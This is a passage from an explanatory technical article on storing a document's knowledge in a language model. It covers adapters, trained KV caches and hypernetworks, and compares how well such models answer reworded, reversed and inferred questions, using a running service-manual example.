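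A company can run a similar check before training by asking the untrained model each practice question several times. Standing instructions will usually pass, because any current model can answer in two sentences or decline to advise opening the heater housing, and training only needs to make it do so more reliably. Student-written answers with reverse KL suit these instructions and seem to disturb the model's other abilities less. The filter interval, error codes and part numbers will fail, because the untrained model is no more likely to give the right value than a wrong one. These need forward KL and teacher-written answers, at least at the tokens that state the fact.

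When a manual contains both kinds of text, training can have two stages, starting with the facts. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on the teacher's answers about each QASPER paper, then continued with student-written answers and reverse KL. The final score was 0.494, well above the 0.390 from student-written answers alone but barely above the 0.485 after the first stage. Using the gated method as the second stage raised the score to 0.559, almost the same as using the gated method from the start.

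## Where the internalised text is stored

The developer chooses which numbers training changes. These can be all the model's weights, the weights of a LoRA adapter, or a KV cache that the software loads before each question. Alternatively, a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can generate an adapter from the manual in one pass, with no training on the manual.

The table compares the four for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number. The ordinary KV cache of the 50,000-token manual would take about 7.4 GB on this model.

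| Container | What training changes | Size | How the company swaps it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | All 8 billion weights | 16 GB | Loads another model | New documents can overwrite old ones |
| LoRA adapter | Two thin tables beside each frozen one | About 44 MB at rank 8 | Attaches or detaches it | It also changes answers to unrelated questions |
| Trained KV cache | Keys and values | About 190 MB | Loads another cache | It needs a training run for every text |
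| Adapter from a hypernetwork | The hypernetwork, once | About 44 MB at rank 8 per chunk of text | Attaches or detaches it | It loses much of a long document |

Training the whole model makes sense for a large, stable collection, such as the six million Wikipedia articles that Lin and colleagues used. The company could never remove an individual manual from such a model.

### One adapter per document

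A LoRA adapter uses a pair of thin tables, A and B, to correct each frozen table, and in practice it covers many frozen tables. In the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, each of the 36 layers has a feed-forward block with three tables of 2,560 by 9,728 weights, or 24.9 million weights per table. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (2,560 + 9,728) = 196,608 weights, less than 1% as many as the table they correct. Covering all three tables in all 36 layers takes 21.2 million weights, which Zhong and colleagues put at 40.5 MiB.

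An adapter's size depends on its rank and the number of weight matrices it modifies, not on the document's length. An adapter for a short text can therefore be larger than the KV cache it replaces. On the 8-billion-weight model, a 44 MB adapter is as large as the KV cache for about 300 tokens, which is less than a page of text.

An adapter can have enough capacity for a text without storing all of it. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* gave each of 300 SQuAD passages its own rank-64 adapter on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Such an adapter has about 160 million weights, and the average passage had 159 tokens, so there were about a million weights per token. After training on 1,000 generated questions per passage, the model scored 57.0 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 85.4 when the passage was in its prompt and 22.0 with neither the adapter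 nor the passage. With that much capacity, the gap between 57.0 and 85.4 must come mostly from the training.

Adapter size matters more when many documents share one adapter. In Figuerola Hurtado's runs, recall fell as the collection grew, and a higher rank recovered most of the loss. Training order matters too. The latent-memory researchers also tried three methods that update a single adapter on one document after another. At the end, the 7-billion-weight model scored at most 1.6 on the SQuAD questions, compared with 22.0 for the untrained model. When they tested a smaller model on each passage after training on just one more, one of the methods got only 5.6% of answers exactly right.

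Even an adapter that holds very little text can make a model worse at unrelated subjects. When researchers attached adapters that each held one story summary of about 730 tokens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 85.2% to 72.4%. The dishwasher company should therefore detach the manual's adapter for questions unrelated to dishwashers.

### A trained KV cache

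Eyuboglu and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and instead train a KV cache, which they call a Cartridge. It consists of key and value vectors for a chosen number of virtual tokens. They optimise these vectors directly, using context distillation on conversations that the model generates about the text. To answer a question, the server loads the Cartridge in place of the text's own cache and appends the question. Servers already manage a separate KV cache for each user, so this needs little new software.

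The researchers tested Cartridges on texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. Averaged across their benchmarks, Cartridges matched the quality of having the text in the prompt, used 38.6 times less memory, and raised peak throughput 26.4 times when many users asked about different texts. With that memory saving, the dishwasher manual would take the space of about 1,300 tokens. Methods that compress an existing prompt or cache without training lost quality quickly beyond twofold compression.

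The training material mattered as much for Cartridges as it does for weights. A Cartridge trained to predict the raw text memorised it perfectly using 107 times less memory, but the model could then do little except recite it.

A Cartridge can also hold a text that doesn't fit in the context window. In one benchmark, a model translates Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. The Llama model with 8 billion weights can read about 128,000 tokens at once. With a Cartridge made from the whole book, it scored 11.0 points higher on chrF, a measure of overlapping characters and words, than with the first 130,000 tokens in its prompt. The Cartridge tied with a hand-picked selection from the book placed in the prompt.

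Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters in the same way, but the caches did better both on questions about the text and on other tasks. One plausible reason is that an adapter changes the calculation for every token, whatever the question, while a cache only adds entries that the model can give little attention when they don't help.

### Doc-to-LoRA: an adapter in under a second

Training an adapter or a Cartridge takes minutes to hours for each text. That is acceptable for a manual that changes once a year, but too slow for a contract that a customer uploads and wants to ask about straight away. *Doc-to-LoRA*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Sakana AI, trains a hypernetwork in advance to turn texts into adapters, using millions of examples. The hypernetwork can then produce an adapter for a new text without further training.

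It works in four steps:

1. The frozen model reads the document once, and the software records its activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork has eight learned vectors, or slots. Each slot compares itself with the activations of all the tokens, gives every token a weight, and takes a weighted average. This is cross-attention, and it yields eight vectors whether the text has 100 tokens or 8,000.
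3. The hypernetwork turns each of the eight vectors into one row of A and one column of B, which makes an adapter of rank 8.
4. It splits a text of more than 8,000 tokens into chunks, makes an adapter for each, and joins them by stacking the A tables and putting the B tables side by side.

Joining tables this way adds up the corrections, since the combined BA equals B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …, with one term per chunk. The dishwasher manual would need seven chunks, giving an adapter of rank 56.

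The training loss is the context-distillation loss with one more average, over documents:

average over C and x of D_KL( p₀(y | C, x) ‖ p_{θ+H(C)}(y | x) )

H(C) is the adapter that the hypernetwork generates for text C, and θ is the model's frozen weights. Training changes only the hypernetwork's 309 million weights. The training data was about 3.2 million texts, most of them web pages with ten generated questions each. Training the main version, for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, took five days on eight high-end chips.

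In the first test, one sentence hidden in filler text gave a four-digit number. A hypernetwork trained for this task on texts of 32 to 256 tokens retrieved the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although the base model can read only 8,000. The longest of these texts were split into 40 chunks, while training had used at most eight. At 128,000 tokens, answering took more than 12 GB of extra memory with the text in the prompt and under 50 MB with the adapter.

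The needle test is easier than it looks. The hypernetwork was always given the same question, "What is the special magic number?", and every document contained one fact worth keeping, so it only had to learn to pick out a number and ignore everything else. A manual has hundreds of facts, and nobody knows which one a technician will need.

Short passages give a better idea of general use. On SQuAD, the adapted model reached 82.5% of its open-book score. On the 100 passages used to test ordinary context distillation, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6%, compared with 65.0% for context distillation with 100 generated questions. Doc-to-LoRA took about a tenth of a second per passage, while context distillation took more than ten minutes. Doubling the rank to 16 improved the results on two of three reading tests.

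Results were much worse on long documents. The longest training text had 2,344 tokens, while the test documents had up to 32,000. Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% of the open-book score on a set of two-hop questions, but only 53% on research papers and 48% on a mixed set of long documents. Ordinary distillation with 25 questions reached 53% on the mixed set. In a repeat of the experiment with a Mistral model, no method of internalising long documents did better than leaving the document out. The manual is longer than any of these texts.

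Doc-to-LoRA also worsens answers to unrelated questions. After it turned a chapter from an unrelated book into an adapter, the model scored 0.126 on the SQuAD questions, compared with 0.175 with the chapter in its prompt and 0.203 after ordinary distillation of the chapter. The hypernetwork may have learned to treat every question as being about the text in the adapter, because every training question was. The researchers suggest adding unrelated questions to the training set.

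### SHINE and CLIK

Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's adapter from the activations that feed into that layer. Other researchers have objected that this ignores dependencies between layers. In ordinary training, the change to an early layer depends on what the later layers do with its output.

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds 148 extra tokens to the end of the document. The model reads the whole sequence using a trained reading adapter, and *SHINE* collects the extra tokens' vectors from every layer. A small transformer then passes information among these vectors, across tokens and across layers in both directions, and outputs the weights of the new adapter. The hypernetwork first learns to reproduce and complete texts, using 6 billion tokens, and then learns to answer questions.

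CLIK, by Zhong and colleagues, instead starts from the adapter, which it represents as a grid of blank pieces arranged by layer and by position within the layer. Over 12 rounds, the pieces exchange information and take in the document's activations through cross-attention. The generator has about a billion weights and is trained with the context-distillation loss.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SHINE scored 63.6 on SQuAD, compared with 86.8 with the passage in the prompt and 22.0 without the passage. On one set of two-hop questions, SHINE scored 60.2, compared with 48.7 with the passage in the prompt, but that set was also in its training data, so part of the gain may come from learning the style of the answers.

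Liu and colleagues also padded the SQuAD passages with other passages, so the same 44 MB adapter had to store more text. The score fell to 53.4 at 512 tokens, 44.5 at about 1,000 and 37.5 at about 2,000, while the open-book score stayed near 85. The decline began well below SHINE's usual limit of 1,150 tokens. A version of SHINE that processes long documents chunk by chunk scored 20.1 on questions about research papers, compared with 42.4 with the paper in the prompt and 14.0 without it.

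Zhong and colleagues retrained all three hypernetworks on the same web texts for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Each hypernetwork produced rank-16 adapters for the same tables. The table gives word-overlap scores from 0 to 100 when the prompt asked for a short answer. The average covers six question sets.

| | SQuAD | Background reasoning (ROPES) | Two-hop (HotpotQA) | Average of six | Chip-hours to train |
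|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 15.1 | 35.6 | 20.7 | 16.8 | – |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 29.6 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 13,000 |
| SHINE | 35.2 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 13,600 |
| CLIK | 46.3 | 49.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 | 39,100 |
| Document in the prompt | 71.1 | 57.1 | 65.2 | 50.4 | – |

Doc-to-LoRA scored lower on average than a model with no document, mainly because its answers were long. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the words in the reference answers, close to CLIK's 82%, but only a fifth of their words were in the reference. Unlike this version, the original Doc-to-LoRA was trained on questions that asked for brief answers. The same caution applies to SHINE, which scored 63.6 on SQuAD with its own training data and a larger model.

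CLIK's lead doesn't come only from its size. A version with half as many weights averaged 23.7, still ahead of the standard SHINE. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged SHINE to the size of the full CLIK, it reached 25.3.

They also found that most of what is specific to a document sits in a small part of the adapter. Their smaller variant shares everything across documents except one B matrix per layer, which leaves 1.47 million weights (2.8 MiB) per document. The average score dropped only from 30.0 to 26.4, with most of the loss on questions that require combining several facts.

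Each of the three hypernetworks works only with the model it was trained for, so the company has to train a new one when it changes models. Training CLIK took 39,100 chip-hours, or about 25 days on 64 chips. This can be worthwhile for a service that has to internalise thousands of new documents a day, but a company with a handful of manuals would do better to train an adapter or a Cartridge for each one.

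### Adapters for whole code projects

A software project can run to millions of tokens, far more than any of these hypernetworks read. In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) condense each project into a single vector of 2,048 numbers, which a hypernetwork turns into an adapter. They tested this on Python projects with a coding model of 1.5 billion weights, which had to fill in the expected value in a software test.

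On projects that the hypernetwork had seen in training, the model got 66.2% of held-out tests exactly right with the hypernetwork's adapter. It got 64.0% with an adapter trained separately for each project, 48.0% with retrieved code in the prompt, and 46.8% with neither an adapter nor retrieved code. On projects that were new to the hypernetwork, the model got 63.8% with its adapter. A vector of 2,048 numbers can't list every function in a large project, so the adapter probably conveys mostly the project's conventions and style.

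A second version keeps a running summary of the project as a vector. Each change to the code updates the summary, and the hypernetwork generates a new adapter from it. On tests taken from the history of unfamiliar projects, this version got 60.3% right, 5.2 points more than a single adapter shared by all projects. If this worked for documents, an engineer could change the filter interval to 300 hours without a new training run. But a manual depends on exact numbers, which a summary vector of this kind is likely to lose.

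### Choosing the right adapter

Once the company has an adapter for each machine, it needs a way to choose which one to attach. In parametric RAG, the software searches for the right document as in ordinary RAG, then attaches that document's adapter instead of putting its text in the prompt. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 version that uses a hypernetwork to make the adapters.

The latent-memory system is a detailed example of this approach. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when their meanings are similar, picks the three or five documents closest to the question. The software then attaches each candidate's adapter to the language model in turn, just long enough to predict the first token of the answer. A small network, trained on questions whose correct document is known, compares the candidates by three signals: the document's similarity to the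 question, the certainty of the first-token prediction, and part of the language model's internal state when it makes that prediction.

Trying several adapters takes little compute because the training is changed so that the frozen model processes the question without any adapter, and the adapter is active only while the model generates the answer. All the candidate adapters can then share one KV cache of the question.

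The next table shows word-overlap scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. NarrativeQA contains questions about the plots of stories. The retrieval rows use the top three results.

| | NarrativeQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Retrieved adapter | 27.7 | 46.6 |
| Correct adapter | 36.8 | 57.0 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 46.6 | 72.2 |
| Correct text in the prompt | 55.0 | 85.4 |

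Choosing the adapter automatically lowered scores by about ten points on each test, and considering five candidates instead of three made almost no difference. The dishwasher company can avoid much of this loss if its software already has a record of which machine the technician is working on.

The system also has to detect questions that need no adapter. The researchers noticed that when a model has a document in its prompt, its uncertainty about the first token of its answer is usually low if the question concerns that document and high if it doesn't. The distilled adapters show the same pattern, so the software attaches the chosen adapter, measures this uncertainty, and detaches the adapter if the uncertainty is above a threshold. On the everyday-knowledge questions, this raised accuracy from 72.4% to 79.4%, about halfway back to the 85.2% of the model without an adapter. Scores on the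 story questions barely changed.

### Combining several adapters

A single adapter isn't enough when a technician asks which of two machines needs its filter changed sooner. Averaging adapters combines them, but reduces each document's correction to 1/N of its strength when there are N adapters. With ten manuals, the correction that makes "400" likely would have a tenth of its strength and be mixed with nine unrelated corrections.

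Averaging the A and B tables separately is worse in principle. For two documents, the result is

¼ · (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms pair one document's B with the other's A, and neither document's training ever produced them.

Adding the adapters without averaging keeps each correction at full strength, but the total change to the model grows. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, measured how much adapters for different passages point in the same direction, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0.001 and 0.025, Doc-to-LoRA's scored 0.144, and SHINE's scored 0.888. If N adapters have equal size and similarity c, their sum is larger than any one of them by a factor of

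√( N + N(N − 1)c )

Adding ten adapters together produces a weight change about 3 times the intended size for fine-tuned adapters, 5 times for Doc-to-LoRA and 9.5 times for SHINE. A change nine times the intended size breaks the model. In tests, SHINE scored 0.0 on SQuAD with five or more adapters added together.

Both hypernetworks compute an intermediate representation of each document before they generate the adapter. Latent Merger combines the documents at this earlier stage. It averages the representations and adds a correction from a small trained network, and the hypernetwork then generates one adapter of the usual size from the result. The small network is trained on sets of two to five passages to match the answers the model gives when it uses each passage's own adapter. The table shows word-overlap scores on SQuAD.

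| | 2 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, adapters added | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, adapters averaged | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| SHINE, adapters added | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SHINE, adapters averaged | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| SHINE, Latent Merger | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE 56.8 when each passage had its own adapter. Latent Merger beat averaging every time, but with ten short passages it kept only about a third of Doc-to-LoRA's score and half of SHINE's. Liu and colleagues measured 22.0 for SHINE's base model with no passage, so little of the ten passages' content was left after merging.

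Adding Doc-to-LoRA's adapters fails, which is surprising because the method itself adds up the adapters of separate chunks. But it was trained to do this on chunks of the same text. In the needle test, 39 of the 40 chunks also contained nothing to store, so their adapters could avoid interfering with the remaining one.

Yang and colleagues also tested questions that require combining two documents. Averaging the representations gave 36% correct answers. The merger trained on SQuAD did no better, because each of its training questions needed only one passage. A merger trained partly on two-document questions, with both documents in the teacher's prompt, reached 42%.

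Cartridges may be easier to combine, because the software can place one trained cache after another, like two manuals in a prompt. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained two Cartridges separately and found that the model could answer questions about both texts when the caches were combined this way.

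## Answering reworded, reversed and inferred questions

Technicians rarely ask a question in the manual's own words. Suppose the manual contains the invented line "Error code 31 means that the rinse pump has run dry", and the company trains a model on it. Four kinds of question show how far the model can take that fact:

| Level | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Error code 31 means that | the rinse pump has run dry |
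| Rewording | The display reads 31. What has gone wrong? | The rinse pump has run dry |
| Reversal | Which code appears when the rinse pump runs dry? | 31 |
| Inference | The display reads 31. How long must I wait before restarting? | Ten minutes, because another page gives that time for a dry pump |

A model might be trained on a manual that lists the fault each error code indicates. A reworded question still gives the code and asks for the fault, while a reversed question gives the fault and asks for the code. An inferred question requires combining several trained statements, for example in two hops. A model with the manual in its prompt can usually answer all three types, as well as questions that follow the manual's wording. A closed-book model, which answers without the manual, may only be able to answer questions that follow the manual's wording.

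### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" do not learn "B is A". They wrote 30 facts about invented celebrities with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked about the facts in both directions, in new words. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights.

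| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The model could handle new wordings of a fact but not the reverse order, for which it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The researchers tried models with 350 million weights or more, a larger training set, a question-and-answer format, and extra facts that appeared in both orders so that the model could learn the pattern, but none of these helped. However, models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

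Berglund and colleagues suggest that models can fail on reversed questions because training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but doesn't make A more likely after B. The model learns to predict A only from the text before it, and B comes after. If the manual always gives the code before the fault, a technician who describes a dry pump may therefore get the wrong code.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

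In the same month, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that models can also fail on reworded questions. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The table shows how often a model with 124 million weights answered correctly.

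| Biographies per person in the training text | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, in different words | 41 |
| Five, in the same words but with the sentences shuffled | 70 |
| Five, in different words and shuffled | 96.6 |

When the model was trained on one biography per person, it could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could answer hardly any questions about it. Larger models and longer training didn't help.

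To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are very simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had in effect learned that someone born on this date, in this city, who studied this subject, works at this company, and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those details. With five varied biographies, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

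This helps explain why varied study material such as EntiGraph's works much better than repeating a document. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one, so rewriting part of a collection may help with the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li warn that once a model has memorised a text in a single wording, it is often too late to fix the problem by fine-tuning.

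### What later work changed

Berglund and colleagues tested models that learn only by predicting the next token. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal test where Llama got 0%. A different way of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also made them much better at reversals. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data and raised the reversal score of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50%.

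These results show that training can overcome the reversal curse, but the model may not learn a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several such training methods on four reversal tests. A method worked only if it made the model predict the first item of the fact, here the code, as well as the second. The models also seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. For the company, this means that the model has to learn to go from fault to code separately, so the training set needs to include questions in that direction.

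Other researchers have extended Allen-Zhu and Li's probing result to ordinary pretrained models. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied a looser kind of generalisation, in which the new fact is likely but doesn't strictly follow. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and fine-tuned a model on statements that Paris's emblem in a certain novel is the crab, without mentioning continents. Then they asked for Munich's emblem, which the model could work out only by using its knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

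They repeated this for 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, generalisation correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with how easily a probe could read the original fact, such as the continent, from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the names were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. A model can thus recall two sets of facts equally well but generalise from only one of them, and the company can't find this out by quizzing the model on the facts themselves.

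### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and very long prompts made the model perform worse. Most of the facts in the documents used made-up words, so that the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining. The researchers checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write its own.

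The first test used the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiment. The model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly with the documents in the prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names it had learned to write during training, and the right name was never one of them. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards familiar answers as well as missing knowledge.

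The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on 100 made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Prompting still did better, but it was far from perfect. Made-up words seem to make long prompts harder to use, since the prompted model also did much worse on the celebrity questions when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

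Another set tested inference with 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but some of these conclusions resemble simple word associations, which a model can learn without logic. Putting the statements in the prompt worked much better, probably because most forms of the argument don't allow that shortcut.

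The last set was closer to a real document collection. It had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations between the categories were real, but the words were invented throughout. For example, the model might read that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals) and that "abmes" are "rony" (warm-blooded). Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning overall, including on simple rewordings.

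On this set, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts offer another way to the answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which could help it answer whether an eagle is a bird. A service manual also contains connected facts, so reversals would probably be easier for the dishwasher company than the near-zero result for isolated celebrities suggests. But an arbitrary code like 31 has few such connections.

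Category holdouts were hard for both methods, and putting the articles in the prompt barely improved on fine-tuning. For some categories, the articles gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. The company's equivalent would be a manual that describes the H60 only as a conveyor machine, followed by questions about its filter, water pressure and cleaning schedule.

### Training on the model's own inferences

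The model could draw conclusions from facts in its prompt that it couldn't draw from facts in its weights. Lampinen and colleagues therefore had it draw the conclusions first and then trained it on them. They used two instructions:

- The model received one sentence at a time and wrote down rewordings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax" it might produce "zax are shorter than trillips".
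- The model received the full set of documents, then one document from the set, and wrote down everything that followed from that document together with the others.

Fine-tuning on the original documents together with the results raised the score on the celebrity reversals to about the level of prompting. It did better than prompting on the made-up comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the tests on the connected articles.

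A model trained on a prompted model's answers can outperform the model that wrote them. One possible reason is that the prompted model wrote its inferences under easier conditions than it faced in the test. It worked on one document at a time and could write out its reasoning at length, whereas in the test it had to judge an answer immediately, with all the documents in its prompt. The researchers mention another possible reason, which is that training gave the model practice with the made-up words.

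The layout of the training examples also affected the results. If one example contains a fact followed by its rewording, the model can predict the rewording from the fact and so learns little from the rewording. Splitting the texts into single sentences consistently improved the results when the researchers had added inferences. The company should likewise put "Code 31 means a dry rinse pump" and "A dry rinse pump triggers code 31" in separate examples.

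With context distillation, the company can do the same by adding reversed questions and questions that combine pages to the practice set. Combining pages is expensive, though. If the company splits the 50,000-token manual into 100 passages and has a model reread the whole manual for each one, the model reads five million tokens, although prompt caching makes most of them cheaper.

The main weakness is that the training set contains only the inferences the model happened to write, and someone has to guess in advance what kinds of question users will ask. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether the benefit carries over to facts without such inferences. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two collections of invented knowledge, each with 7,140 documents, but added inferences for only one. On the other collection,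 the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The company would have to repeat the process for every new manual.

### Reasoning before answering

Chaudhry and colleagues also tried leaving the training documents unchanged and instead teaching the model to reason before it answers. They fine-tuned the model on the facts, showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The model learned to write out relevant facts from memory and combine them, so they were in its context when it answered.

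On syllogisms, this did about as well as having all the documents in the prompt. It also worked on the second collection, where the model had no such practice. So a skill at using stored facts can carry over to new facts, as Tang and colleagues found with their skill vectors.

Strict reversals, which the model can't work out from any other fact, remained difficult. On the invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning still failed with 16 attempts, even though the researchers had this time also trained the model to write random names from the list, so that every name was a possible answer. With reasoning, the model did better, but still much worse than with the facts in its prompt. To find the free-diver who swam with a mythical Kraken, it went through the celebrities one by one, recalled what each was known for, and stopped when a description matched.

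This turns a reversed question into a series of forward ones. It might work for a dishwasher with 40 error codes. With thousands of part numbers, the answer would be very long, and the model would still have to generate the right number and recognise it. Chaudhry and colleagues found that models often failed to recognise it.

### When the original text works better than the weights

Retrieval avoids the need to guess future questions, because it puts the original text in the model's context. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, studied when this has an advantage over storing the information in the weights. The title comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze. When they later became hungry, they went straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they needed it.

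The researchers trained small models from scratch, some with retrieval and some without. The retrieval software was designed to always supply a relevant document, in most tests along with a few irrelevant ones. One test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a worked translation. A model without retrieval could recite the whole definition, and could translate any symbol when the definition was in its prompt, but it failed to translate those symbols from memory. A model with retrieval translated them very well.

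In a test of reversals, the models trained on 20,000 facts about invented things and on the reverse of all but 200 of them. The model without retrieval scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, while the model with retrieval did very well. This goes further than Berglund and colleagues' attempt to teach the pattern with extra examples. After training on thousands of reversals, the models could reverse a fact in their prompt but not one stored only in their weights.

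Retrieval helped less when models could answer using associations learned in their weights. On a version of the connected articles in which similar things shared many properties, models did well with or without retrieval. When the researchers removed most of these hints, both did worse and the advantage of retrieval became clearer, though it was still modest. In a maze test modelled on the rat experiments, retrieval helped models find objects that they had passed but never had to look for, though they still often failed.

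A model also has to learn how to use retrieved text. Without training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the missing reversals. The same change reduced its score on the codebooks to about 6%. Large commercial models already learn to use retrieved text in pretraining, so they are more likely to fail at the search, which these experiments left out.

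### Newer and larger models

Larger models seem to handle reworded questions better. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 10,000 facts, answered correctly 65.9% of the time when the test almost repeated the training sentence, but only 17.7% of the time on another kind of question. A model with 27 billion weights reached 53.5% on reworded questions. Recall didn't always improve with size, however. It was 86.8% for a model with 4 billion weights and 75.9% for one with 8 billion.

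Models have not become better at reversing newly trained facts as they have grown larger and more capable. GPT-3 failed at every size from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model, failed in the same way in 2026. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models, up to 8 billion weights, didn't close the gap for questions that chain several facts either.

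Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning may grow with model size, because larger models make better use of their prompts. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their experiment on connected articles with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Fine-tuning on the model's inferences did better than ordinary fine-tuning with both the larger and the smaller model.

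Results are better for facts that models learned in pretraining. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original text leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, though, they could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Differences in wording had no measurable effect on any model.

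The direction of a question still mattered. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones without reasoning. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

Facts on Wikipedia usually appear in many other places, often in both orders, while a line in a service manual may appear nowhere else. Even within Wikipedia, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for the most popular pages. A model is unlikely to recall the company's error codes better than obscure Wikipedia facts unless its training material states them in several wordings and in both orders.

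## Using a learned fact as a step in reasoning

Suppose a developer trains a model on the new fact that Lena Hart, an invented woman, is now a citizen of Japan. A user then asks who the head of state of Hart's country is. The answer, Emperor Naruhito, depends on two facts: Hart's country is Japan, and Japan's head of state is Naruhito. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Japan is the bridge entity, which links the two facts and doesn't appear in the question. A technician who reads 31 on the display and asks how long to wait before restarting is also asking a two-hop question, with the dry rinse pump as the bridge.

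If the model can write before it answers, it can note that Hart is a citizen of Japan and then recall Japan's head of state. Otherwise it has to recall Hart's country and use it to find the head of state within the single forward pass that produces the first word of the answer. Models often fail at this even when they know both facts.

### The two-hop curse

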